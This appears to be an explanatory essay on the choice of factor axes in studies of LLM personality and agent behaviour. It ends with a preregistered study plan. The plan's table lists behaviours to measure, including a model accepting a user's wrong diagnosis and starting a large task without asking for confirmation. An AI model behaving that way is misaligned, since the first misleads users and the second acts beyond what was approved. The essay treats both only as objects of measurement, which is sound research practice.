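The researcher has to choose the behaviour and write down the predictions in advance. Every behaviour that the factors predict points in some direction in the factor space, so a researcher who chooses later can easily find one that suits the preferred axes. If the direction that predicts patience lies along the warmth axis, warmth is a convenient axis for studying patience. To argue that warmth is a general dimension, the researcher needs several different behaviours that line up with the same few axes.

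Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, provide data that could support this kind of test. They studied 27,803 records of AI agents, built on 80 models, using tools, writing software and doing other tasks. They removed the estimated effects of the task and of the harness (the software through which a model acts), then kept features that were stable within tasks, consistent across tasks and different between models. Varimax rotation gave two factors for the agents' actions. "Planful" agents keep stating what they will do next, and "deliberate" agents analyse each observation before acting.

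Planfulness correlates at 0.38 with success at the task and deliberation at 0.06. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the direction that best predicts success is 9 degrees from planfulness. But planfulness correlates at 0.42 with a model's release date and deliberation at −0.24, so the direction that best predicts release date is 30 degrees from planfulness on the other side. With 80 models, each angle could easily be off by 15 degrees, so these results don't favour the varimax axes over nearby ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness directly aids success, but newer models may simply be both more planful and more capable.

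Many studies of model personality test claims in ways that are unlikely to prove them wrong. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of comparing a model's average Big Five scores with people's. Human averages lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale in one reference sample, so a model that gives the same answer to every item can look human once the reverse-keyed items are scored. They cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted tests to put theories in "grave danger". To test a claim about axes this way, a study has to name a rival rotation and a result that would favour it.

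### Defining an axis by a stated contrast

Researchers don't always need natural axes. They can define warmth as the average rating of a model's replies on one published list of behaviours minus their average on another, or define a direction in the activations as the difference between two average activations. A rotated version would measure something else, but others can repeat the original measurement and check whether it is reliable and useful.

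The Assistant Axis is an example. Lu and colleagues used it for steering and also tracked models' positions on it during conversations. Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to their default persona. The models moved away from it when users made emotional disclosures or asked them to reflect on their own workings. Low positions on the axis were also associated with harmful or bizarre replies, so a developer could monitor a model's position without believing that the axis is a basic dimension of its character.

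The direction of a contrast still depends on what the researcher compares. Suppose the default assistant resembles the ordinary, individual characters on the list used to compute the Assistant Axis. Suppose also that fantastical and collective characters differ from these by equal amounts in perpendicular directions. If half the list is fantastical and a tenth is collective, the contrast lies 11 degrees from the fantastical direction. If those proportions are swapped, the angle is 79 degrees. Researchers therefore need to publish the comparison list with the axis and avoid comparing scores from different lists.

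The claim also has to be as narrow as the definition. The data can support the claim that a model scores higher on the study's list of warm behaviours, but the claim that warmth is one of the two dimensions of chatbot personality would need one of the other designs.

### Keeping the conclusions that survive every rotation

If nothing in the data fixes the axes, researchers can repeat the analysis with each defensible rotation and report what stays the same. In the example of rule-following and candour, the largest factor explains 49% of the variance without rotation but only 33% after varimax, so the claim that one factor dominates depends on the rotation. Under every rotation, behaviours of the same kind correlate more strongly than behaviours of different kinds.

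Some conclusions hold for a limited range of axes. Chatbot A, at (1, 0), scores higher than chatbot B, at (0, 1), on warmth and on any axis less than 45 degrees from it. If all the defensible axes for the first factor lie within 20 degrees of warmth, a researcher can safely report that A scores higher on that factor. With only two factors, a researcher can easily check every angle and report the range over which a ranking holds.

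Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, face the same problem in measuring abilities. They explain scores on 12 benchmarks with a few hidden skills, which depend on a model's family, its size and the amount of training data. To fix the axes, they choose "anchor" benchmarks that each measure only one skill. They note that researchers usually choose anchors using knowledge of the subject or earlier studies, some of which rotated the factors. A different rotation could therefore suggest different anchors.

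One anchor per skill supplies just enough zero loadings to fix the rotation. Different choices of anchors then fit equally well and predict the same benchmark scores, but they can lead to different estimates of how much "reasoning" improves in a larger model.

Rotation can't overturn some conclusions, such as the weak link Zhao and colleagues found between agents' behaviour and self-reports. Their six behavioural factors, four of which describe the agents' language, had an average absolute correlation of 0.11 with self-reported Big Five scores. The reported p-values imply that about 65 models had both kinds of score. With that many, unrelated scores would give an average of about 0.10. Rotating the language factors could make one correlation larger, but the sum of the squared correlations would stay the same if the factor scores are uncorrelated.

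The list of rotations should include those that rival researchers prefer and the several solutions geomin can return from different starting points. Leaving out a rotation that weakens a conclusion would make the conclusion look more robust than it is.

### A complete study plan

Suppose a team wants to know whether chatbots vary along warmth and assertiveness, or along engagement and bluntness. The second pair of axes is the first rotated by 45 degrees, the largest possible difference between two perpendicular pairs. The team publishes the following plan before collecting any data.

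The respondents are 50 models in their default state, each from a different family. The team analyses each model's average over ten runs, so that the factors mainly describe differences between models. Using one model per family makes the respondents less related, although models from different families can still share training data.

The items are the eight behaviours on the circle, with six requests for each. The behaviours are evenly spaced so that the choice of items doesn't favour either theory. The models write free replies, which avoids the bias towards one end of an answer scale that *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* found. Judges can have the same bias, so half of the rating questions ask how strongly a reply shows the behaviour and half ask how strongly it shows the opposite. Two judge models from different developers rate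 every reply, and people rate a sample.

The models answer under six conditions: without a special prompt, as a complaints desk, as a tutor, as a brainstorming partner, and without a special prompt in Spanish and in Japanese. A pilot study checks that the spread of at least some behaviours changes substantially between conditions. The full design needs 50 × 6 × 48 × 10 = 144,000 replies.

The team fits two factors to the six covariance matrices together, assuming the same loadings and factor correlation in all six. Fixing the axes of two factors that may correlate requires three conditions, so the team can use the other three to test this assumption. The team also repeats the analysis, leaving out one condition at a time.

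Eight further behaviours, which play no part in the factor analysis, test the rival predictions:

| Held-out behaviour | If warmth and assertiveness are right | If engagement and bluntness are right |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges a user's frustration before continuing | High warmth | Low bluntness |
| Mocks a clumsy question | Low warmth | High bluntness |
| Asks whether earlier advice worked | High warmth | High engagement |
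| Ends the exchange as soon as it can | Low warmth | Low engagement |
| Starts a large task without asking for confirmation | High assertiveness | High engagement |
| Waits for instructions when a task stalls | Low assertiveness | Low engagement |
| Keeps a correct answer under pressure | High assertiveness | High bluntness |
| Accepts a user's wrong diagnosis | Low assertiveness | Low bluntness |

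For each behaviour, the team calculates the direction in the factor space that best predicts it and records which theory's prediction is closer. A theory is supported if its prediction is closer for at least seven of the eight behaviours. If the directions were random, a given theory would meet this threshold about 3.5% of the time. If the theory is right and its factors predict each behaviour at 0.5, it would do so about 85% of the time. Both figures assume that errors in the eight directions are independent, so the team replaces them with estimates from simulations based on the pilot data.

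The decision rule has three steps. First, the plane has to replicate between random halves of the models, with congruences after target rotation well above those from shuffled items. If it doesn't, the team makes no claim about dimensions. Second, the axes from the six conditions have to lie closer to one theory's axes than to the other's in at least 95% of random resamples of the models, and the assumption of constant loadings has to pass its tests. Third, the held-out behaviours have to support the same theory.

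If the last two steps agree, the team reports that the data favour the winning pair over its rival for these models and conditions. If they disagree, or the axes change when one condition is left out, the team publishes the plane and each model's position in it without treating any axes as privileged. If the conditions consistently put the axes about 20 degrees from warmth and assertiveness, the team reports that angle and tests it on new models before giving the factors new names.
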